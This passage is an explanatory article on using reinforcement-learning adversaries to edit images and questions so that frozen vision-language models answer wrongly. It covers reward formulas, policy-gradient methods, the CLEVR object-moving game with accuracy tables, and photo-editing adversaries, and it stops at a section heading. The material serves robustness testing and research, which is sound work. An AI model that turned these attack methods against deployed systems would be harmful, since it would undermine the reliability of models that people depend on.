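# Reinforcement-learning adversaries that edit inputs to expose failures in vision-language models

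## Background: fixed models, learned adversaries and rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. It usually combines an image encoder, which converts the image into lists of numbers, with a large language model, which processes those numbers together with the user's words and writes a reply. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, such as which side of a bottle a phone is on. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) lists VQA among the many applications of VLMs, along with image captioning and multimodal reasoning.

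VLMs score well on standard VQA tests but still make mistakes on simple pictures. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a case with a phone and a bottle in which a model located the phone correctly but gave the wrong location once a canister stood nearby. The canister has no bearing on the question and would not change a person's answer.

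Several research groups now look for such failures by training a second system, the adversary, to cause them. They use reinforcement learning, a method of learning from scored attempts, to train the adversary to change the image, the scene or the question until the VLM gives a wrong answer where the right one is known. Each change is called an edit. The VLM under test is the target model, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed while the adversary learns. The questions are harmless. Work on making a model produce forbidden content, often called jailbreaking, uses some of the same tools for a different purpose.

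### Adversarial examples, access and validity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. The classic kind comes from image classification, where a program assigns a label such as "cat" to a picture. The attacker adds a small disturbance to the pixel values, too faint for a person to notice, and the label changes. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the usual formulation, which for a single image reads:

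maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the disturbance, F the model, y the true answer, and L a measure of how far the output is from the truth. ε limits the size of the disturbance, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, the attacker may change every pixel a little, while p = 0 allows changes of any size to a few pixels. VLMs get this weakness from their components. Developers often reuse an image encoder already trained on images alone, and a disturbance that fools the encoder makes it pass misleading numbers to the language model.

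How an attacker finds δ depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* assumes this kind of access to the VLM's image encoder. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks into those that receive the model's probability for each label and those that receive only the final label. When a VLM returns only a written answer, the adversary learns whether the answer was right but not how close the model was to giving a different one. Black-box attacks are still studied more often. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain, Arık and Thakur tabulate, covering jailbreaks and data poisoning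 as well as wrong answers, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box access. Reinforcement learning suits the black-box case because it needs only a score for each attempt.

Faint pixel changes leave the objects in a scene where they were, so the correct answer stays the same and nobody has to check it. Most adversaries trained against VLMs instead change the meaning of the input by moving, adding or removing an object, or by writing a new question. People can see these changes, and the resulting pictures can be ones that a camera might record. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) give the example of a box between two spheres. A model asked whether there is a box between the spheres should say yes wherever the box moves, as long as it stays between them. If the answer changes while the box is still between the spheres, they count it as a failure of reasoning.

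But if the box moves out past one of the spheres, "no" becomes correct, and an experimenter who still expects "yes" will record a failure that did not happen. When an edit changes the meaning, trust in a reported failure therefore depends first on a validity check, a test that the edited input still has a known, unambiguous correct answer. In computer-generated scenes, a program can recompute the answer from a scene graph, a structured list of the objects with their attributes and positions. Photographs have no such list, so researchers rely on measures of image similarity or on another model's judgement, and both can be wrong.

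### An attack as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward. The environment is whatever turns the action into a reward and, in longer tasks, a new state. Nobody shows the learner the correct action, so it tries actions and finds out which ones earn more. Its rule for choosing is the policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s. These probabilities may at first be spread over many actions, but they shift during training towards actions that have earned high rewards.

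In the example of the phone on the desk, the state is the photograph together with the question about the phone. The adversary's policy proposes an action, such as placing a canister at a certain spot beside the bottle. The environment makes the edit, runs the validity check to confirm that the phone and the bottle are still where they were, and then gives the edited picture and the question to the target model. If the edit is valid and the answer is wrong, the adversary receives a reward. The adversary then moves on to another photograph or tries the same one again.

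The target model is part of the adversary's environment, like the rules of a game. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its target in these terms. The target can be treated this way only because its weights are frozen. If it learned during the attack, the value of every edit would change while the adversary was discovering it, and the problem would become a contest between two learners.

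*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) is an influential precedent, from outside vision, for freezing an opponent and training a policy to beat it. The researchers used simulated robots that played two-player games such as a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. They froze players that others had trained for at least 680 million time steps, then trained new opponents against them for 20 million steps with only black-box access. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to prevent it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed and not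 by obstructing it. The odd posture was not enough by itself, since a completely limp opponent won less than 1% of the time in this game. Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to around 10%, but a new adversary trained the same way beat the retrained runner too. Jain, Yang and colleagues present their work on VLMs as a parallel to such research.

Attacks on VLMs mostly last one step, unlike games, where a player has to accept a poor position now for a better one later. Mouselinos and colleagues limit each episode (one complete run from first state to last) to a single action because they say there are no long-range consequences to model. The reasons for using one step are fairly general. The target answers each edited input independently, with no memory of earlier attempts. An adversary can move several objects at once, or write a whole question, and submit the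 result as one action. And where the only feedback is whether the answer was right, splitting an edit into ten small moves would add nine queries that give the adversary little to learn from. In the one-step case, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward over the images and questions in the training set.

More steps make sense when the adversary can measure partial progress, as in Domico and colleagues' attack on an image classifier that reveals its probabilities. At each step the adversary changes five of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture, each by at most 0.05, and its reward is based on the drop in the logarithm of the true label's probability. The state includes the current picture and the classifier's current output, so the policy can respond to partial progress. The episode ends when the predicted label changes or the steps run out. A VLM that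 answers only "left" or "right" does not provide this gradual signal.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to search for an edit to one particular image, with nothing kept for the next. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) allows 10,000 queries per attack and counts the attack as failed if it has not found a disturbance that fools the model by then. Its method adjusts two lists of 3,072 numbers, each with one entry for every colour value of the disturbance. The lists do not take an image as input, so their values are fitted to the image being attacked. Domico and colleagues call attacks that treat every input as a separate problem "stateless". They train a policy that takes the image as input, so that the same parameters can produce edits for any image. To test this, they divided 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection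 of small photographs, into 5,000 for training and 5,000 held out. During training, the success rate rose by up to 13.2%, and the number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%.

A search must query the target for every new image, while a policy needs extensive training but can then propose a one-step edit without querying the target at all. A policy's success can also be better evidence of a recurring weakness. An edit found after thousands of queries on one image may exploit something peculiar to that image, whereas a policy that fools the target on images it wasn't trained on must be relying on something the images have in common. This evidence holds only if the test images are new. Mouselinos and colleagues trained separate adversaries on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and they compare training on a set of one to an ordinary attack on a single image. An adversary trained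 and tested on the same ten examples is closer to a search than to a reusable policy.

### The reward

Most of the rewards in this literature are versions of one formula, which in its plainest form is

R = V × F − λ(1 − V)

V is 1 if the edit passes the validity check and 0 if it does not. F is 1 if the target answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. A valid edit earns 1 if it fools the target and 0 if it does not. An invalid edit earns −λ whatever the target answers, where λ is the size of the penalty. Multiplying F by V prevents the adversary from collecting rewards by painting over the phone or asking about an object that is not in the picture.

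Jain, Yang and colleagues use this structure for an adversary that writes questions, and multiply the first term by a diversity score. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a question 1 if the target answers wrongly, 0 if it answers correctly and −1 if the question is unanswerable, which is the plain formula with λ = 1. Other versions change the middle value, the reward for a valid edit that does not fool the target. Bao and colleagues, who train an image editor, give 0.2 for such an edit and 0 for an invalid one. Mouselinos and colleagues, who rearrange computer-generated scenes, subtract 0.1 for such an edit and 0.8 for an invalid one.

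F must also account for the target's original answer, because a target that was already wrong about the original picture has not been fooled by the edit. Bao and colleagues start only from images that the target answers correctly. Mouselinos and colleagues also keep images that the target answers incorrectly, but give a reward of only 0.1 for changing a wrong answer. When the adversary writes a new question, there is no earlier answer to compare with, so F depends entirely on the person or system that judges the reply.

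The penalty matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that a policy produces valid edits with probability v, and that the target answers a share f of those valid edits wrongly. This share is the fooling rate, the figure that most studies report in one form or another. The average reward is then

v × f − λ(1 − v)

Two invented policies illustrate how λ, the penalty for an invalid edit, affects training. A bold policy makes drastic edits, of which half are valid, and 80% of the valid ones fool the target. A cautious policy makes valid edits 95% of the time, and 30% of those fool the target. With no penalty, the average reward is 0.40 for the bold policy and 0.285 for the cautious one, so training favours the bold policy even though half of its edits are useless. With λ = 1, the averages are −0.10 and 0.235, so training favours the cautious policy. The preference switches at a λ of about 0.26.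 The target is the same in both cases, but the fooling rate among valid edits would be 80% for the adversary trained without a penalty and 30% for the one trained with λ = 1.

In an experiment by Jain, Yang and colleagues, the penalty mainly increased the share of valid questions. Removing it lowered that share from 83.44% to 75.82%, while the fooling rate stayed almost the same, at 47.47% against 47.58%.

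A policy that maximises this reward produces frequent failures, but nothing in the formula encourages varied ones. An adversary with one trick that works 60% of the time gets a higher reward than one with ten different tricks that each work 40% of the time. When Jain, Yang and colleagues removed both diversity terms from their reward, the fooling rate rose to 66.70%, the highest in that comparison, and the questions collapsed into a few templates such as "How many...". The full reward lowered the rate to 47.58% but raised the number of distinct skills tested from 108 to 126, which makes it more useful for finding where a model is weak.

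The reward also doesn't depend on how much an error matters. A misread road sign and a miscounted row of cups both earn 1. The fooling rate alone is a poor measure of how often the target fails in ordinary use, because the adversary chooses inputs to mislead it. A rate of 50% means that half of this adversary's valid edits, as judged by this validity check, fool the target. An adversary with more training or a wider choice of edits might fool the same model more often.

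### How the policy learns from the reward

The training methods in common use rest on one rule. After an attempt, the algorithm makes the action more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. The gap between the two is the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a measure of how much better a specific action is than the average in a given state. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the basic update as the average of

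∇ log π(a | s) × A

The first factor is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more probable. The sign of the advantage A determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude scales the step. The target model affects the update only through the reward used to compute A, so black-box access is enough.

Methods differ in how they estimate the expected reward. An actor-critic method learns both a policy, called the actor, and a second network, called the critic, which predicts the reward from the state. In a one-step attack, the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic has learned that edits to a cluttered scene earn 0.7 on average, a reward of 1 gives an advantage of 0.3. In a scene where the critic predicted 0.1, the same reward gives an advantage of 0.9, so unexpected successes change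 the policy more. Mouselinos and colleagues use a version called advantage actor-critic (A2C).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large changes to the policy based on one batch of attempts. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. For example, if an edit had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further improvement until the adversary has collected new attempts. The algorithm can therefore train on the same batch several times without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result was 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit. PPO normally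 also uses a critic. Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train their robots, and Domico and colleagues used it to train their attacks on classifiers.

The limit can also reduce variety. *DAPO* (2025), a study of language models learning mathematics, points out that under the same band an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while an action already at 0.9 is not constrained. Common choices can therefore quickly become almost certain while rare ones gain probability slowly. In the study's early runs, the sampled answers in some groups became nearly identical. An adversary under the same limit may well settle early on whichever edit worked first, apart from any effect of the reward.

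Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's limit but drops the critic. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same input, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. For attempt i the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard version also penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. For an adversary that writes questions, this penalty helps keep the questions readable. Omitting the critic saves memory and computation, since the critic is often about as large as the policy. With a black-box adversary, however, every attempt in the group requires its own query to the target.

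Suppose the adversary proposes eight valid edits to the photograph of the desk. Two fool the target and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful edit therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each unsuccessful one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The algorithm raises the probability of the two successful edits and lowers that of the other six. The exact advantages depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives about +1.62 and −0.54.

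Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one edit in a group of eight works, its advantage is about +2.65; if four work, each has +1.00. This is useful for finding unusual failures, but it also magnifies errors in the validity check, because an invalid edit that passes the check in a group with no genuine successes gets the largest advantage.

If all eight edits fail to fool the target, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that photograph. The same happens if all eight succeed. Against a strong target, most groups can be uniform early in training. If each edit has a 2% chance of success, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch is full. This restores a steady signal but takes more queries, and the adversary still learns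 nothing from inputs on which every edit fails.

The penalty for invalid edits can supply a different signal, which teaches the adversary to make acceptable edits before it has learned to make effective ones. If none of the eight edits fools the target but two are invalid and earn −1, the six valid ones have an advantage of about +0.58 and the two invalid ones about −1.73. Bao and colleagues' reward of 0.2 for a valid edit works in the same way. Several groups also train the adversary before reinforcement learning begins. Bao and colleagues train their editor on distractors already known to fool the target, because the untrained editor tended to insert the object the question was about. Xu and colleagues teach their question writer the required formats before using any reward.

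## Controlled experiments in computer-generated scenes

When a computer program draws a picture, it has a record of every object in it, so a validity check can be exact. In 2022, Mouselinos and colleagues used this to build a two-player game in which an adversary moves the objects in a scene and a target model answers the same question before and after. The scenes and questions come from CLEVR, a dataset for testing visual reasoning. Two of the target models answer more than 99% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly.

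### The CLEVR dataset

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) presented *CLEVR* (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning), a dataset of 100,000 images and about a million questions, with 70,000 of the images set aside for training. They wanted a test that a model could not pass by guessing from the wording. In earlier VQA datasets, people often asked what covers the ground when the picture showed snow, so a model could answer "snow" without looking. Johnson and colleagues selected questions so that the possible answers to each kind of question came up about equally often. A model given only the questions scored about 12.5% on questions about colour, no better than guessing among eight colours.

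Each CLEVR image shows three to ten simple solid objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. (Mouselinos and colleagues describe CLEVR as having four colours and two to ten objects, but their own examples include all eight colours and their code requires at least three objects, so this looks like a mistake.) The computer generates a random scene graph, then draws the image from it. Whether one object is left of, right of, behind or in front of another depends only on their positions on the ground relative to the camera's direction, so each relation is definitely true or false, even where a person might be unsure.

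Every question also has a short program that computes its answer. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects in the scene graph and counts them. Harder questions need more steps. For "How many things are left of the red cube?", the program finds the red cube, selects everything to its left and counts those objects. If the cube is at 0 on the left–right axis, a sphere is at −2 and a cylinder is at −1, the answer is two. An adversary may move the cylinder to −3, because the program still returns two. Moving it to 1 makes the program return one, so that edit is invalid.

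The program must also confirm that the question still has a single answer. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?", which makes no sense if an edit moves a second cube to the sphere's right. Such mistakes are easy to make even with a complete scene graph. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a test of how VLMs handle uncertainty, includes 600 questions made by filling new templates from CLEVR scene graphs. A check of the labels flagged 138 of them. In 93, the description did not pick out a single object, in 24 there was more than one correct answer, and in 21 the recorded answer contradicted the scene. Mouselinos and colleagues reduced this risk by reusing CLEVR's original question code, which checks that the question can still be answered in the edited scene and computes the answer.

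### How the adversary moves the objects

The more successful of the study's two adversaries receives the scene graph and the question. Its input has ten slots for objects, each listing an object's position, colour, shape, material and size, and unused slots hold an empty marker. A relation network, a neural network designed to compare objects, turns this input into a list of numbers. The researchers had already trained that network to answer CLEVR questions, with 97.6% accuracy, so the adversary did not have to learn how questions relate to the objects in a scene from its rewards alone.

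The next layer determines the move. It has ten output heads, one for each object, and each head gives separate sets of probabilities for the object's shifts along the x and y axes. Both axes run from −3 to 3, and the researchers divided each into seven bins after finding that this worked better than continuous values. Each object therefore has 7 × 7 = 49 possible moves, and ten objects have 49¹⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, possible combinations of moves.

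The network can handle so many combinations because it assigns probabilities to each object's x and y values separately, rather than to each complete move. For ten objects it produces only 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 probabilities, from which the adversary draws an x and a y value for each object. The probability of the complete move is the product of the probabilities of the twenty values drawn. This saves a great deal of computation, but it restricts the policy because the draws are independent once the scene and question are fixed. The adversary cannot, for example, make the cube go left only when the sphere goes right. It can still make one particular arrangement very likely by giving high probability to each of its parts.

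The new scene must then pass two checks, which the researchers call enforcers. The scene-constraint enforcer applies the limits that CLEVR's makers used. The centres of any two objects must be at least 0.25 units apart, objects must be at least 0.4 apart along the directions that define left, right, front and behind, and at least 200 pixels of each object must be visible. Without this check, the adversary learned to stretch the whole scene. The question-relevance enforcer runs the question's program on the new scene graph and rejects the scene if the answer has changed.

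If the scene passes both checks, the graphics program Blender draws it and the target answers the same question again. If it fails either check, the adversary gets a penalty immediately, and the scene is not drawn or shown to the target.

The researchers aimed for scenes in which no object hides another, but the 200-pixel rule allows objects to be partly hidden. In such a scene, the recomputed answer would be correct but harder to work out from the picture, although people handled the edited scenes well in a small test.

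### What the rewards favour

The reward is 1 for an edit that changes a correct answer and 0.1 for an edit that changes a wrong answer, even to a correct one. It is −0.1 if the answer stays the same and −0.8 if the scene fails either check.

For questions that the target originally answered correctly, the average reward is easy to work out. As before, v is the share of edits that are valid and f is the fooling rate. A valid edit earns 1 with probability f and −0.1 otherwise, which averages 1.1f − 0.1. The average over all edits is then

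v × (1.1f − 0.1) − 0.8 × (1 − v)

In an invented example, one type of edit is valid 90% of the time and fools the target in 10% of valid cases. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.8 × 0.1, or about −0.07. Another type is valid only 60% of the time but fools the target in 40% of valid cases. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.34 − 0.8 × 0.4, or about −0.12. Training therefore favours the safer edit, although it succeeds in only 9% of all attempts and the riskier one succeeds in 24%. If the penalty for an invalid scene were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the averages would be about −0.001 for the safer edit and 0.16 for the riskier one, so training would favour the riskier edit. The two averages are equal at a penalty of 0.65.

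An adversary that always made valid edits but never fooled the target would earn −0.1 per edit, slightly more than the riskier edit's −0.12. If only 60% of its edits are valid, an adversary has to fool the target in more than about 42% of the valid cases to earn more than −0.1. The penalty of 0.8 therefore steers training away from edits that often break the rules, even though some of those edits would have exposed failures when valid.

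The penalty can also help the adversary learn to make valid edits before it learns to make effective ones, because this one-step A2C training subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward to get the advantage. Early in training, when many scenes are invalid, the critic might predict −0.5. A valid edit that does not fool the target has a reward of −0.1, so its advantage is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the policy makes it more likely. Later, when most edits are valid and some succeed, the critic might predict 0. The same edit then has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes less likely.

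### How far accuracy fell

The game had seven target models, all specialised for CLEVR rather than general-purpose VLMs like those in use today. SAN uses attention to give some parts of the image more weight than others. In FiLM, the question adjusts how the network processes the image. RN is a relation network that works from pictures. IEP and TbD translate the question into a sequence of steps and carry out each one with a small neural network. MDETR is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it also detects the objects in the picture. The researchers built the seventh target, a transformer that receives the scene graph instead of the picture and so has perfect information about where everything is.

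The researchers lacked the resources to train one adversary on all of CLEVR, so they drew random subsets of 10, 100 or 1,000 examples, which they call mini-games, and trained a separate adversary for each. They repeated the training thirty times with different random starting points. The table gives each target's percentage accuracy against the adversary that uses the scene graph. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the runs for each mini-game size.

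| Target | All of CLEVR, unedited | Average, size 10 | Average, size 100 | Average, size 1,000 | Worst, size 10 | Worst, size 100 | Worst, size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 68.4 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 48.0 | 75.6 | 90.8 |
| RN | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 47.0 | 63.2 | 90.0 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 48.0 | 74.4 | 93.9 |
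| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 69.0 | 91.1 | 95.5 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 60.0 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| Scene-graph transformer | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 77.0 | 92.6 | 95.1 |

MDETR's accuracy, the highest of any target, falls from 99.7% to an average of 93.7% in games of ten examples, and to 60% in the worst game. In games of 1,000 it falls only to 98.5% on average, but the share of wrong answers still rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. MDETR and TbD, the models that do best on ordinary CLEVR questions, also lose the least accuracy in the smallest games. They lose five or six percentage points, about half as much as SAN, FiLM, RN and IEP.

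The edits can look trivial. Moving the objects in one scene changed FiLM's answer from purple to brown when it was asked for the colour of the block left of a big blue matte ball. TbD counted two tiny matte cylinders in one picture but one in the edited version, which contained the same objects. Questions about how many objects there were or whether something existed were the easiest to exploit, and Mouselinos and colleagues suggest this is because such questions often take more steps to answer.

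The scene-graph transformer helps separate visual errors from other errors because it receives no images. Its accuracy still falls by 7.5 points in games of ten, compared with 12.3 points for FiLM, which starts from almost the same accuracy. Poor vision may account for part of the difference, though the two models also differ in design. The adversary tended to place objects close together when it played against the transformer.

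The drops in brackets beside these accuracies are relative to the starting accuracy, so they are larger than the drops in percentage points. In the worst of its ten games, SAN falls from 80% to 28%. That is a drop of 52 percentage points, but the figure in brackets is 65%, since 52 is 65% of 80. The starting accuracy in the column of averages is the target's accuracy on all of CLEVR, while in the worst-game column it is the target's accuracy on that game's examples before any edit.

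The worst results for size 10 need particular care because each depends on only ten examples. An appendix gives them to two decimals, and each equals the target's accuracy on all of CLEVR times a whole number of tenths. For example, MDETR's 59.82% is 0.6 × 99.7%. The adversary therefore seems to have changed four of the ten answers for MDETR, three for TbD, five each for FiLM, RN and IEP, six for SAN and two for the transformer.

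Picking the lowest of thirty results also produces a bad figure by chance. If each answer in a ten-answer game had an independent 6% chance of changing, which is about MDETR's average, the worst of thirty games would usually have two or three changed answers. It would have four or more in about 6% of such thirty-game experiments. Selection alone would therefore produce most of the gap between 94% and 60%, although some scenes may also be easier to exploit than others.

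The doctoral thesis *Visual and Language Reasoning in Deep Learning Models* (Mouselinos, 2025) nevertheless uses these worst cases as its main result. It reports that FiLM's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 48.0%, but the first figure covers all of CLEVR and the second covers only ten edited examples. It also concludes that every model fell well below the human score of 92.6%. This is true of the worst games, but MDETR and TbD average above 92.6% at every game size, and FiLM, IEP and the transformer also do so in games of 1,000.

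### Scenes used in training and the adversary's input

The researchers trained an adversary on the examples in a mini-game and measured its success on the same mini-game. They describe no test on new scenes. All these figures therefore measure how many failures training can find in a fixed set of scenes, not how often the finished policy would fool the target elsewhere.

In a game of 1,000, a single policy has to find effective edits for many scenes and questions, and the average loss is between one and three points. The loss may be smaller in large games because few weaknesses are common to many scenes. But Mouselinos and colleagues point out that larger games are also harder to optimise, so an adversary with more training might have done better. Training longer on the large games, then testing on held-out scenes, could help to decide between these explanations.

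The study's second adversary took pixels as input instead of the scene graph and was much weaker. In games of ten, FiLM averaged 93.6% against this pixel-input adversary and 83.9% against the state-input adversary, which had the scene graph. The pixel-input adversary changed none of TbD's or MDETR's correct answers in games of ten. In games of 100, it lowered MDETR's average by about one point.

Mouselinos and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the attack is stronger when the adversary works from scene graphs instead of pictures. One is that a scene graph is more structured and less ambiguous, so it is easier to learn from. The other is that networks trained on pictures may all ignore the same details, so an adversary that works from pictures would miss the same details as its target. The stronger attack is black-box only with respect to the target, since the adversary needs an exact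 list of the objects in the scene.

The researchers also tested whether the average drops differed from zero. With the scene graph as input, all of them were significant at the 5% level. With pixels as input, six of the 21 drops in accuracy were not significant, five of them in games of ten. Even a significant result is weak evidence, because the drop counts correct answers that changed. It can never be negative, and a single changed answer raises the average above zero. The test can support the claim that the edits had some effect, but judging the size of that effect requires the accuracies.

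A second measure counts every changed answer, whether or not the original was correct. In games of ten, the state-input adversary scored 23.9% against SAN on this measure and 14.2% on the accuracy measure. Against MDETR, it scored 6.6% and 6.0%. SAN answers more than a quarter of ordinary questions incorrectly, and many of its wrong answers are evidently no more stable than its correct ones.

### Training on all placements of a few objects

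If a target model fails because its training data lacked certain arrangements of objects, training it on more examples might help. Mouselinos and colleagues had little success when they added the adversary's scenes to one model's training, so they set up a smaller problem in which they could generate every possible arrangement. They placed objects on a 7 × 7 grid. Two objects give 49² = 2,401 combinations of positions, and three give 49³ = 117,649. Four would give 5,764,801, which was too many to compute, so the researchers fixed one object in place and moved the other three, which again gave 117,649 combinations.

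Mouselinos and colleagues trained RN, FiLM and TbD on some of the placements and tested them on the rest. Some question sets required one reasoning step, some required two, and others mixed both kinds. According to their conference slides, the number of questions ranged from one to ten. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random divisions of the data, and averaged the three models' results because the models behaved similarly.

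This experiment measures how much of the space of possible edits the training data must cover before the remaining edits stop causing errors. It does not use an adversary. A model that had learned a general rule for "left of" would need relatively few examples, while one that had only memorised its examples would fail on most new placements, however many it had trained on.

The models needed more data as the task became harder, and no single amount was enough for every case. The number and complexity of the questions had the greatest effect on how much data they needed, followed by the number of objects. A model counted as robust only if its accuracy was close to 100% on the placements left out of training.

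In the thesis, Mouselinos adds that the improvement levelled off quickly as the share of training placements grew, and concludes that no dataset could cover every arrangement of a full scene. Even one per cent of the 49¹⁰ joint moves for ten objects would give about 800 trillion scenes, while CLEVR has 70,000 training images.

But a model can answer most questions about the arrangements even if its training data does not cover them. FiLM gets 96.2% of ordinary CLEVR questions right after training on a minute fraction of all possible scenes, so some of what it learned carries over to new ones. The exhaustive experiment is better evidence about the last few per cent of errors, which an adversary looks for. It also used simplified datasets with at most ten questions, whereas CLEVR has 90 question families, and this wider variety may lead a model to learn more general rules.

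Mouselinos's two accounts of the experiment disagree about how question diversity affects the amount of data a model needs. More diverse questions increase it according to the 2022 paper, but in the thesis, models trained on a mixture of one-step and two-step questions became robust with fewer examples than models trained on simpler sets. The thesis presents no new measurements, so it remains unclear whether mixing questions reduces the number of examples needed for robustness.

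### Position and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game against current VLMs. The 2025 thesis repeats the results for the original targets, although a separate chapter on geometry uses OpenAI's VLM GPT-4V. The accuracies in the table are therefore results for specialised models from 2022 and do not estimate how often a current VLM would fail.

Researchers still use CLEVR's tools to test newer models. *CVT-Bench* (2026) has 100 scenes made with the CLEVR graphics code and 5,703 questions about how objects are arranged from different viewpoints. The models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, identified the labelled objects correctly, so errors on these scenes are less likely to come from failing to recognise an object. *CVT-Bench* varies the viewpoint in its questions but doesn't use an adversary to choose where the objects go.

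Studies that move an object systematically resemble the game more closely. *CIVET* (2025) placed an object in each cell of a 9 × 9 grid in turn and asked VLMs about its properties. Accuracy varied considerably between cells, although the correct answer stayed the same. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) also found that position had a strong effect, with higher accuracy towards the edges of the image than in the middle. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

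These results make it plausible that an adversary could still fool newer models by moving objects, but they do not show how often. With one object, a researcher can try all 81 cells, but three objects on the same grid have 531,441 combinations of positions. With that many, it becomes worth training a search that learns from its earlier attempts.

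## Experiments with trained image editors on photographs

A photograph has no scene graph, so no program can recompute the right answer after an edit. In the CLEVR game, the adversary could only move objects on a grid, but a modern image editor outputs a complete new picture and can change anything, including the objects the question is about.

Bao and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind, Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT), in February 2026. Their adversary is Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The target is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with about seven billion weights. The full method alternates between training the adversary and training the target, which stays frozen while the adversary trains.

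### From photographs to training pairs

The photographs come from VStar, a dataset with questions about where objects are in relation to each other. For each object named in a question, the annotations include a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around the object. These boxes were the closest thing the researchers had to a scene graph.

They began by making the scenes more crowded. They placed each photograph on a blank canvas of 1536 × 1536 pixels, shrinking it if necessary, and used the image generator OneReward to fill in the rest. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the description of the new surroundings. Its instructions were not to mention the objects in the question, because a second bicycle in the added area, for example, could make a question about "the bicycle" impossible to answer. The "clean" pictures in this experiment are therefore photographs with computer-generated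 surroundings.

The researchers then used the larger VLM to filter the results. They discarded pictures that it classed as AI-generated or as collages of unrelated photographs, and pictures in which it found more copies of a named object than the original contained. Every picture is partly AI-generated, but the prompt instructs the VLM to answer "Real Photo" if there is any doubt, so the check for AI generation mostly removes pictures with glaring faults, such as malformed hands or garbled text.

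Next, the researchers kept only the extended pictures on which the target answered correctly. For each picture, the larger VLM proposed distractor objects to insert, giving a position and a short description for each. A program rejected any proposal that overlapped the box of a named object or whose description contained a keyword for one. OneReward painted in the distractors that passed, and the researchers added a picture to the dataset only if the target now answered incorrectly.

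The two checks on distractors apply to the proposal, not to the finished picture. A search for the word "bicycle" would miss a proposal for "a bike", and a generator can paint something that doesn't match the description. The final selection makes such mistakes more common in the dataset than among the proposals, because a spoiled question can easily lead to an answer that counts as wrong.

The resulting dataset matches each clean picture and question with a version of the picture that fooled the target. The researchers used supervised training on this dataset to teach Qwen-Image-Edit to turn the clean picture into the misleading one. Because they discarded the unsuccessful distractors, the dataset doesn't show how often a distractor works.

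### Reinforcement learning for a picture generator

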